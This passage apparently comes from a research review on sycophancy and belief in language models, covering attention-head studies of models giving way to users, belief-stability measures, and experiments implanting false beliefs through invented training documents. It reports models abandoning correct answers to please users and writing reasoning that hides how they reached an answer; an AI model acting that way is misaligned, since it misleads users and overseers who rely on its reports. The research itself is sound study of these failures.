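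In Llama, a few early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues took the questions on which Llama always gave way and replaced the outputs of four of these heads with their outputs from a run without the opinion. Llama then gave way on only 13.5% of those questions. The early heads strongly encoded the user's answer but not the right one. Later heads, which retrieve the answer, switched from encoding the right answer to encoding the user's when the prompt included the opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

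### Why "Are you sure?" works differently

The same early heads mattered when the user disagreed with the model's first answer and named another, as in transcript B, and eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. When the user instead wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same. The heads' effects in the earlier setting had a correlation of 0.73 with their effects when the user named an answer, and 0.27 with their effects when the user only asked if the model was sure.

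Several of the heads that mattered only for this empty challenge encoded the right answer after the user's message. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer, which would be closer to an override. Gemma changed its answer under the challenge on only 12 questions, too few to analyse, so the finding comes only from the other two models.

These heads might encode the right answer for a simpler reason. The model had just written that answer, so any component could read it in the conversation. A head has to identify the previous answer to steer the model away from it, but the model needn't still be treating that answer as correct.

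According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), it is still not well enough understood how post-training produces sycophancy inside a model. Chen and colleagues partly answer this by comparing Llama before and after post-training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both versions. The post-trained model's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had before post-training (0.116 against 0.051), while the effect of the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed (0.118 against 0.117). Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism through which assertions in the text already influenced the answer.

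### Whether the model registers the error

Pandey (2026) defends the override account in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, using twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and again by how much it differed between users with correct and incorrect opinions. In the median model, the two rankings shared two-thirds of their top heads. Models therefore seem to process a user's mistaken claim with many of the same components they use to judge a statement on its own.

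Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. Sycophancy fell tenfold from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which differ only in post-training, but most of the top heads were still shared. Pandey concludes that models detect the error in a false claim even when they agree with it.

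The experiment with Gemma shows that these heads help the model resist, but not what they do when it gives way. Gemma resisted 72% of the time before the intervention, and Pandey's rankings average over all the prompts, so the error signal could be strong when the model resists and weak when it agrees. To show that the model overrides the signal when it agrees, a researcher would have to examine only those cases and find the signal at full strength.

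A signal that the user is wrong doesn't show that the first answer survives. A model could represent that Sydney is not the capital without retrieving "Canberra". The signal also may not exist for opinions. On contested questions with no right answer, Pandey found that many of the same heads were involved, but the direction they wrote into the activations was almost at right angles to the one for factual error. So in transcript C, the model may have no suppressed judgement that the user is mistaken about compulsory voting.

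### The user as one source among many

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models give way through the same process they use to revise answers when given any new information, but that they give too much weight to a user's bare assertion. They tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions the models had answered correctly, adding a claim that a particular wrong option was right. The models also followed such claims from other sources, and followed an apparently credible source more often than the user. They adopted a source's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. They still followed the user more often than a neutral third party whose claim had equally little support.

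Shapira and colleagues then told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is hard to explain if the model kept its first answer and only told the user what the user wanted to hear. But both versions also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any motive to please the user. And if training instilled a habit of agreeing, that habit could persist even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

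Models that resist users' suggestions also tend to resist suggestions from more credible sources. On questions where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. When Shapira and colleagues zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

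This shared machinery is good evidence against a mechanism devoted to pleasing users, but it doesn't rule out an override. A component that replaced the model's own answer with whatever the text asserts would do so whether the assertion came from a user or a textbook. The layer-by-layer results are needed to distinguish an override from recomputation, and they favour recomputation for stated opinions in small models.

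### Belief dominance

These experiments mostly examine the moment when a model picks an answer. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) instead followed two competing answers while a model reasoned in writing. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each prompt asserted a falsehood, for example that a man who worked in Paris had worked in London, and then asked about it.

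To find out what an activation represents, they inserted it into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They counted an answer as present in the activation if the continuation mentioned it. An answer's belief dominance is the share of examined activations in which it is present. If Canberra is present in 30 of 100 activations and Sydney in 50, Canberra's dominance minus Sydney's is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so Sydney dominates.

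The table gives the median difference, with positive numbers favouring the model's original answer.

| What the prompt contained | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, asserted as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
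| The false answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Asserting the false answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it, so the measure doesn't just reflect which words appear in the prompt. Whichever answer the models went on to give, the original or the false one, usually dominated. If the models that gave the false answer were simply overriding the original one, we might have expected the original to dominate until the end.

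Some of this match may come from the written reasoning. A model writing an argument for London will have activations about London, and a reader could predict its conclusion from the text. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave comparing dominance with the generated text to future work.

To test whether the representations affect the final answer, they also added an activation for the losing answer at regularin­tervals during the reasoning. On the factual questions, this moved the gap between the two answers' logits in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the answer they strengthened. Chance alone would do this about half the time. The results show that the representations influence the decision, but the figures don't measure how often the model's answer changed.

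### One reply, several internal routes

Models may give way through more than one mechanism. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to make it agreeable in three ways: out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A judge model read the replies and chose among five conditions, two of which had no such persona. It was right 57.8% of the time. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier using the activations separated the three kinds of agreement perfectly.

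Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the judge didn't see the system prompts used to compute the activations. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the personas and relied on the situations to produce each kind of agreement, and the classifier still reached 96.7%. The classifier could have been detecting the kind of situation, and they accept that the separation may reflect regularities in the text. But they also found that some attention heads mattered specifically for agreement out of warmth, while none mattered specifically for either of the other two kinds.

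Jain and colleagues didn't track whether a correct answer survived, so their results don't favour either account. But their results make it risky to infer from one example of "Sydney" how the model arrived at the next, because the model could override the correct answer in some conversations and recompute its answer in others.

### What written reasoning shows

Models that reason before answering add another stage, because they can recompute the answer over many words as well as over layers.

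In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that commit it to the user's mistake. The study used four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and school science questions that each model usually got right. A simulated user described a personal stake in the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, Duszenko restarted the model 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counts as an anchor if it lowers the rate of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. For example, a fall from 16 right answers before the sentence to 4 after it is a drop of 60 points.

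In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that colliding tectonic plates cause tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first strongly favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer, and the probabilities of the two answers reversed. In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained such a sentence, called an anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones.

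Probes trained to predict the coming commitment were right 55% to 68% of the time at the end of the user's message, where chance is 50%, and 73% to 78% at the anchor. The message therefore only partly determines the outcome. Duszenko hypothesises that agreeing requires the model to suppress what it knows, and that this leaves a trace in the activations. The results don't support this equally in all models. In one of the four, a classifier that read only the text did better than the probe.

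*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without written reasoning in six older models. The table shows how often each model switched from a correct answer to a suggested wrong one, both when the user made the suggestion and when the user attributed it to a Stanford professor.

| Model | User, no reasoning | User, with reasoning | Professor, no reasoning | Professor, with reasoning |
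|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

Reasoning made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet more resistant to the suggested answer. In the three open models, Feng and colleagues used a refined version of the logit lens to track how much each model favoured the suggested answer over the original. Before Qwen had written a word, its last layer already favoured the suggestion. This preference grew as the models wrote in conversations where they finally gave way. It reversed when reasoning brought them back to the original answer, usually without any mention of the suggestion in the text.

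The written reasoning can also obscure how the model reached its answer. When the models gave way on factual questions, the most common flaw was inconsistency, where the text supported a different answer, or none, but the conclusion gave the suggested one. The override account predicts text that supports the right answer until the last line. Other responses invented facts or made calculation errors that led to the suggested answer, which looks more like recomputation. On subjective questions such as the one in transcript C, the models mostly listed the advantages of the suggested view and left out the drawbacks.

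*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* compares the reasoning that eight models wrote for opposite answers to the same question. Each model was given a document that contradicted what it had learned, and the prompt either presented the document as a new source or told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The similarity between the two pieces of reasoning averaged 0.78 in these cases, compared with 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.14 for reasoning about unrelated questions. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning differed reliably when its answer did.

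Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was asked under two different prompts for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, an astronomer whom the document called a politician. It wrote each time that he discovered comets and taught the guitar. It rejected the document under one prompt. Even when it gave way under the other, allowing that another Seki might be a politician, its response still contained the information behind the right answer.

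The similarity score understates how much changed. It mostly reflects subject matter, so two texts about the same astronomer will score high even if one ends with "so the document is wrong". Each model also contributed only 3 to 13 pairs. The reasoning did not usually contradict the answer. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, a search found only one confirmed case in which the model had concluded that the document was wrong. Feng and colleagues found inconsistency far more often, perhaps because their category includes reasoning that supported no answer.

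### Belief or available information

Even a clear case of override wouldn't show that the model believes its first answer. Someone who moved last month may start to give their old address and then correct themselves. The old address is still in memory and came to mind first, but they don't believe they live there. Nor would a lack of override show that the model doesn't believe its first answer. A secretary taking dictation can write that Sydney is the capital of Australia without thinking of Canberra, and still believe that the capital is Canberra. The two accounts describe how the model produced its reply, not what it takes to be true.

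Much of what survives in these experiments could be information rather than belief. The first answer is still in the conversation, the model can still retrieve it from its weights, and facts that support it can appear in the reasoning. For any of this to count as a belief, the model has to use it as a believer would, which was the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. Pandey's error signal comes closest because the model relies on it to resist false claims, but it is unknown what the signal does after the model has agreed.

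In a case like Transcript B, a researcher could test whether the surviving signal for Canberra still guides the model. After the model has written "Sydney", the researcher could ask it indirect questions about the capital, then ask them again with the signal erased from the activations. If the answers fitted Canberra before the erasure and Sydney after it, the signal was still guiding them, and there would be good reason to call it a belief that the reply had concealed. If the answers fitted Sydney both times, the signal would be only a leftover record of the first answer.

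## How stable an answer must be to count as a belief

People who believe something normally go on believing it when the subject changes or they learn something new. Tests on a single conversation can't show whether a belief lasts. One theory includes this persistence in its definition of belief, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models.

### A threshold and a stability requirement

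On the threshold account, Ana believes that the library closes at six if her credence in it is high enough. Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, published in 2014, also requires her credence to stay above the threshold when she supposes any other claim that she doesn't believe is false.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, and Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that the library has switched to its holiday timetable. She is certain that it closes at six on the normal timetable and thinks there is a 50% chance that it closes at six on the holiday one. Her credence that it closes at six is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is enough for belief on the threshold account. But she hasn't rejected the possibility that the holiday timetable has started, and if she supposes that it has, her credence falls to 0.5, so on Leitgeb's account she doesn't believe that the library closes at six.

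Ana's beliefs don't have to survive supposing claims that she rejects. For example, someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia rejects the claim that Sydney is. But they have no reason to reject the claim that a user thinks the capital is Sydney, and supposing this should leave their credence in Canberra high. In the earlier calculation, it fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

Taken literally, the requirement rules out almost every belief short of certainty. Suppose Ben also has a credence of 0.8 that the library closes at six, because his memory is hazy, and he has tossed a coin without looking at it. His credence that either the library doesn't close at six or the coin landed heads is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so he doesn't reject that claim. If he supposes it is true, his credence that the library closes at six falls to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold. Leitgeb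 accepts that what people believe depends on which possibilities they distinguish, so Ben can believe that the library closes at six as long as he leaves out the coin. Anyone who tests a model for stability must similarly choose which claims to include.

### A graded measure

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replaced the all-or-nothing requirement with a score. For a claim *P* that the model believes,

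γ(*P*) = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims *x*),

where *x* ranges over every claim in the test that the model doesn't reject, apart from *P* itself, and *t* is the threshold for belief. If support for *P* stays above the threshold given 88 of 100 such claims, its graded stability is 0.88. Under Leitgeb's original requirement, *P* would fail, just as it would if it survived none of them.

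Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities with probes. They trained the first probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The "neither" examples were statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." They counted a statement as a belief if the probe gave "true" the highest probability, and as rejected if it gave "false" the highest. They set *t* to the lowest probability of truth among a model's beliefs. The value of *t* ranged from 0.36 to 0.56, so their standard for belief is weak. To estimate Pr(*P* | *x*), they trained a second probe on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*."

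They applied the method to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and to three subjects. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for what drugs treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The probability that the probe gave a claim on its own accounted for a little under half of the variation in stability, so one claim can be much less stable than another with the same probability.

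It is less clear what the scores measure. Whether Surat is in India has no bearing on where Norminsk or most other cities in the test are. Supposing an irrelevant claim wouldn't change a coherent believer's credence, so nearly all of their beliefs would score close to 1. The models' lower scores must come largely from the influence of irrelevant text on their activations, and partly from how Dies and colleagues estimate the probabilities. Their main method lowers the estimate for *P* when the model doubts *x*. A second method without this feature gave scores much closer to 1, although it mostly ranked claims in a similar order. So no fixed score, such as 0.9, can separate belief from something less.

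But sensitivity to irrelevant text might be what matters when a user challenges an answer, because "Are you sure?" is also irrelevant to where Surat is. To test this, Dies and colleagues paired claims that had almost the same probability according to the probe but differed in stability. They asked each model whether each claim was true or false, then challenged the answer three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They recorded the probability of the model's original answer at the start and after each challenge, then averaged the sizes of the changes. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, then to 0.85 and 0.70, the changes would be 0.15, 0.05 and 0.15, an average of about 0.12.

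The less stable claims moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The chance of a result this lopsided would be well under 1 in 10,000 if stability made no difference and the combinations were independent, but they aren't independent, because all the models judged claims from the same three collections. The effects were also small, with the less stable claims moving only 1 to 3 percentage points more per challenge in the median model. The 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, was entirely positive in 11 and entirely negative in one.

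The measure of movement also treats a rise in support for the original answer the same as a fall, so it doesn't show how often a model gave way. Graded stability is a promising way to compare many claims, but researchers can't yet use a claim's score to predict whether a model will abandon that claim in a particular conversation.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

In *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), researchers tried to give models false beliefs and then tested how deep the beliefs went. An advantage over testing existing beliefs is that the researchers know where each belief came from. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One of the milder claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

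They compared three methods. One was a system prompt asserting the claim, which they chose as the most convincing of 20. Another edited the weights that store a particular fact. The last trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted. They then measured belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For the cake claim, they asked for the code for a smart oven and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
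- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives scrutiny. They told the model that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal resemblance** is whether the model's activations for the claim look like its activations for known truths.

Editing the weights did badly throughout. The system prompt and the invented documents both passed the generality test for most claims. After either method, an ordinary truth probe also classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Only robustness clearly separated the two methods. Models that had learned a claim from documents usually defended it, sometimes citing details from those documents, while models that were given it in a prompt often stopped asserting it.

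This affects how to interpret transcript B, because a user's remark about Sydney is also text in the prompt. If the model said that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney, and a probe marked Sydney as the capital, that would be good evidence that the model was using the claim in that conversation. But a model can pass both tests on a prompted claim and still abandon it when someone challenges it, so these results wouldn't show that the new belief was as deep as the old belief that Canberra is the capital.

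The robustness tests also have a weakness, because they too put pressure on the model. One included an instruction for the model to answer according to what it "actually" believed and not what it had learned in training. A model that then gives up a claim it was prompted to make may just be following the latest instruction, as it followed the earlier one.

The three tests can also disagree about a single claim. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. For the claims that contradicted basic science, belief was shallow even after training on documents. Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe that searched for any direction in a smaller model's activations that could separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the plausible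 events from after the model's original training and three of the five from before. They point out that detecting a claim this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The probe relied partly on how normal or surprising a statement was, and their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Stability against what

A model can be stable under one kind of test and not under another. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine frontier models grade text, for example by deciding whether a reply was harmful. The researchers chose items on which the models were likely to be uncertain. When they repeated the question or made trivial changes to the prompt, each model changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts. A second language model that argued against the verdict over ten turns, adapting to each reply, changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, depending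 on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine when asked again, but the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure. Where the correct verdict was known, the changes made under pressure nearly always reduced overall accuracy.

Tests such as MASK use agreement between repeated answers to establish a belief. This agreement shows only one kind of stability, because a model that gives the same answer every time the question is repeated may still change it when someone argues against it.

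How stable a model's beliefs appear also depends on whether researchers measure its statements or its actions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compared both before and after long interactions. The researchers measured actions by giving the models tasks in which the choice of tool or action implied a position. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 had changed only 24.9% of its stated positions, less than half GPT-5's rate, but 40.0% of its actions, about the same as GPT-5. Stated positions mostly shifted in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones.

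Models from different companies tended to disagree on these questions, so the results probably overstate how unstable models are in general. Some of the changes will also be chance differences between samples. The changes were smaller when the models only read political books and other long texts, with Grok 4 changing most, on 27.2% of political questions.

To test whether the relevant arguments caused the change in the reading experiment, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 had changed 90% of its answers on a small set of conservative texts, and it still changed 83% to 90% with those sentences blanked out. The researchers conclude that a text's general slant matters more than its content on the topic. But 200 sentences is a small part of a book, and Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when given only the 50 most relevant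 sentences. For that model at least, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to have been enough to change its answers. If a text's general slant can change a model's position on gun control, the change is hard to defend as a response to evidence.

### Beliefs that other beliefs depend on

Sokol and colleagues got every model they tested to back down on claims such as 2 + 2 = 4. They distinguish a belief's certainty from its centrality, which is how much else a believer would have to revise if the belief turned out to be false. Someone may be certain what they had for breakfast, but they would have to revise little else if they were wrong. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is more central, because giving it up would undermine all counting and measurement.

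A belief's centrality is a reason to keep it even when you can't answer an argument against it. People who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still believe that things move. They conclude that the argument must contain a mistake, which none of the models did.

The least central of the five claims was that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which is similar to the claim about Canberra. Some models from 2025, including a Gemini model, accepted Barcelona instead after the user argued that the two of them were friends and that friends must trust each other. These models changed their answer under pressure, without being given any evidence. But many people would probably also give up a belief about a distant country's capital if a confident friend contradicted it, so the models may still have had an ordinary belief about Madrid.

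### Political positions

Transcript C concerns an opinion, and stability is one of the few tests available for opinions. In *Do Words Reflect Beliefs?*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) collected 12 models' responses to 19 statements about economic policy. Eight of the models leaned left and four leaned right. They then presented the statements again, each with an argument, and labelled a position a true belief if the model kept it and a pretence if the model changed it.

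Kabir and colleagues report in their summary that up to 95% of left-leaning models' responses remained consistent under challenge, but this figure doesn't measure resistance to arguments. They tested the models in three conditions, with no role, playing a left-wing person, and playing a right-wing person. They called a model consistent on a topic if it firmly held one position in at least one condition and never firmly held the opposite one, so a model could count as consistent even if it gave way in the other two. With no role, the left-leaning models changed their position on 52% of statements and the right-leaning ones on 42%.

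The word "pretence" is also misleading. Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument hasn't necessarily been pretending, although these arguments were mostly rhetorical questions that gave little reason to change. The models may have had no settled view. Kabir and colleagues found some support for this by sampling several answers to each statement and measuring how much their meaning varied. For example, one model's answers on whether protectionism is sometimes necessary ranged from agreement to disagreement, and the model also changed its position when argued with. The best result was for a model where this variation distinguished the positions that changed from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.78. For most of the other models, it did somewhat better than chance.

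The models were mostly small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting result is that stability varied by topic. A model that leaned left overall might keep supporting one left-wing policy when challenged but stop supporting a closely related one after a single argument. A researcher who wants to know whether the model in transcript C believes in compulsory voting would therefore have to test that opinion rather than the model's general political outlook.

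### Errors, revisions and trained firmness

A definition of belief based on stability alone would have to give the right result for a stubborn error, a good belief that someone rightly gives up, and an answer that a model keeps only because training rewarded firmness.

The stubborn error is the easiest of these cases. The model that defended baking cakes at 450°F was wrong, but beliefs can be false. It used the claim in its work, argued for it and kept it while reasoning at length, so it is reasonable to say that the model believed it. Dies and colleagues accept that a highly stable belief may be unreliable, and they advise against treating stability as a score to maximise.

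But stability alone isn't enough for an answer to count as a belief. A notice with the wrong opening hours will keep showing them however often people object, yet a notice has no beliefs. A chatbot instructed to answer "450°F" to every question about cakes would be just as steady. The model trained on invented documents differs from the notice because it applied the claim to ovens and budgets that nobody had mentioned in connection with it. A test of stability must therefore also check for this kind of generality.

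On Leitgeb's theory, a belief can be stable even if someone later rightly gives it up, because it doesn't have to survive suppositions that the person rejects. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.95 that a museum is open on Mondays. She thinks there is a 1% chance that its website lists it as closed on Mondays if it is in fact open, and a 50% chance if it is closed. Her credence that the website lists it as closed is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345, so she rejects that possibility. When she reads the listing, her credence that the museum is open falls to 0.0095/0.0345, or about 0.28, and she should change her mind. Her belief may still have been stable until then.

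Counting how often a model changes its answer does not capture this distinction. Under Kabir and colleagues' rule, Ana's belief would count as a pretence. A test of stability should therefore use challenges that contain no evidence, as Dies and colleagues did, or compare the model's change of answer with the change the evidence justifies.

Trained firmness is harder to deal with. Developers have begun to train models to withstand pushback, and Sokol and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of such training data for Claude Opus 4.7. Rewarding firmness has the opposite effect to the agreement bonus described earlier. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and keeping the first answer adds 0.5. Suppose also that a user's good argument lowers the model's credence in its first answer to 0.3. On a question with two possible answers, keeping the answer scores 0.8 on average and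 switching scores 0.7. The model therefore defends an answer it now thinks probably wrong, and a researcher who measured only how often the model kept its answers would mistake this for a stable belief.

A position that came from training can still be a belief, since all of a model's beliefs come from training, and children learn their multiplication tables partly through rewards. In Kabir and colleagues' study, the researchers had changed the politics of three of the four right-leaning models through training, yet the right-leaning group kept its positions at least as often as the left-leaning models did. Dies and colleagues likewise found that models trained to follow instructions usually had more stable beliefs than the same models before that training. Sokol and colleagues suggest judging a claim by whether the model protects it against kinds of pressure that its training didn't include.

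Another test is whether a model's firmness depends on the claim. A model that is firm about everything keeps its wrong answers as often as its right ones, so its firmness, like habitual hedging, doesn't show what it believes. Gemini 3 Pro was more selective. When Saadat and Nemzer told it that it was wrong, it abandoned 8% of its right answers but corrected 35% of its wrong ones. A general habit of firmness can't explain that difference, although it may have contributed to the low rate for right answers.

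### What stability shows about the four transcripts

In transcript A, the model never stopped favouring tungsten, so its hedge doesn't make its answer unstable. If it also gave tungsten when the question was reworded, relied on it in calculations and kept it after further empty challenges, we would have good grounds to say it believed the answer throughout. But stability doesn't show how confident the model was, because credences of 0.8 and 0.99 could both stay above the threshold in every test.

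In transcript B, a high average could hide the failure that matters. Suppose support for Canberra survives 98 of 100 claims, and the two exceptions are claims that the user favours another city. The graded stability would be 0.98. That score would support saying that the model believed the capital was Canberra before the user disagreed, but it wouldn't show whether the belief survived the disagreement, because it gives those two claims no more weight than the rest.

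Comparing the stability of the two answers would be more useful. After the model has written "Sydney", a researcher could continue copies of the conversation with an unrelated task, a neutral request to answer again, or a different user. If the model soon returns to Canberra, as most of the models did when Dutta and colleagues asked again, then "Sydney" was the less stable answer and is a poor candidate for a belief. If the model keeps answering "Sydney" in every copy and also uses it to plan a visit to parliament, the user may well have changed the model's belief. Asking "Are you sure?" after "Sydney" would be less informative, because a deferential model might change its answer again out of deference.

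The results for transcript C depend on what has to remain stable. With a threshold of 0.7, a model whose credence that voting should be compulsory is always about 0.55 never believes it. But its view that the question is close could be stable enough to survive arguments from both sides. If its credence instead follows each user's unsupported assertions, it has no stable opinion.

Leitgeb's theory doesn't fit transcript D well, because it assumes a believer whose credences obey the rules of probability. Such a believer would be certain from the start that there are 41 whole numbers from 10 to 50, and couldn't have believed 40. A real model can make the mistake every time someone asks, so its first answer may be very stable until a user explains the error. Changing the answer then shows that the model can respond to a reason. If the model keeps answering "41" through both bad arguments and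 challenges that give no reason, that answer is stable in a way that "40" was not, because a sound argument led the model to give up "40" and no sound argument exists against "41".
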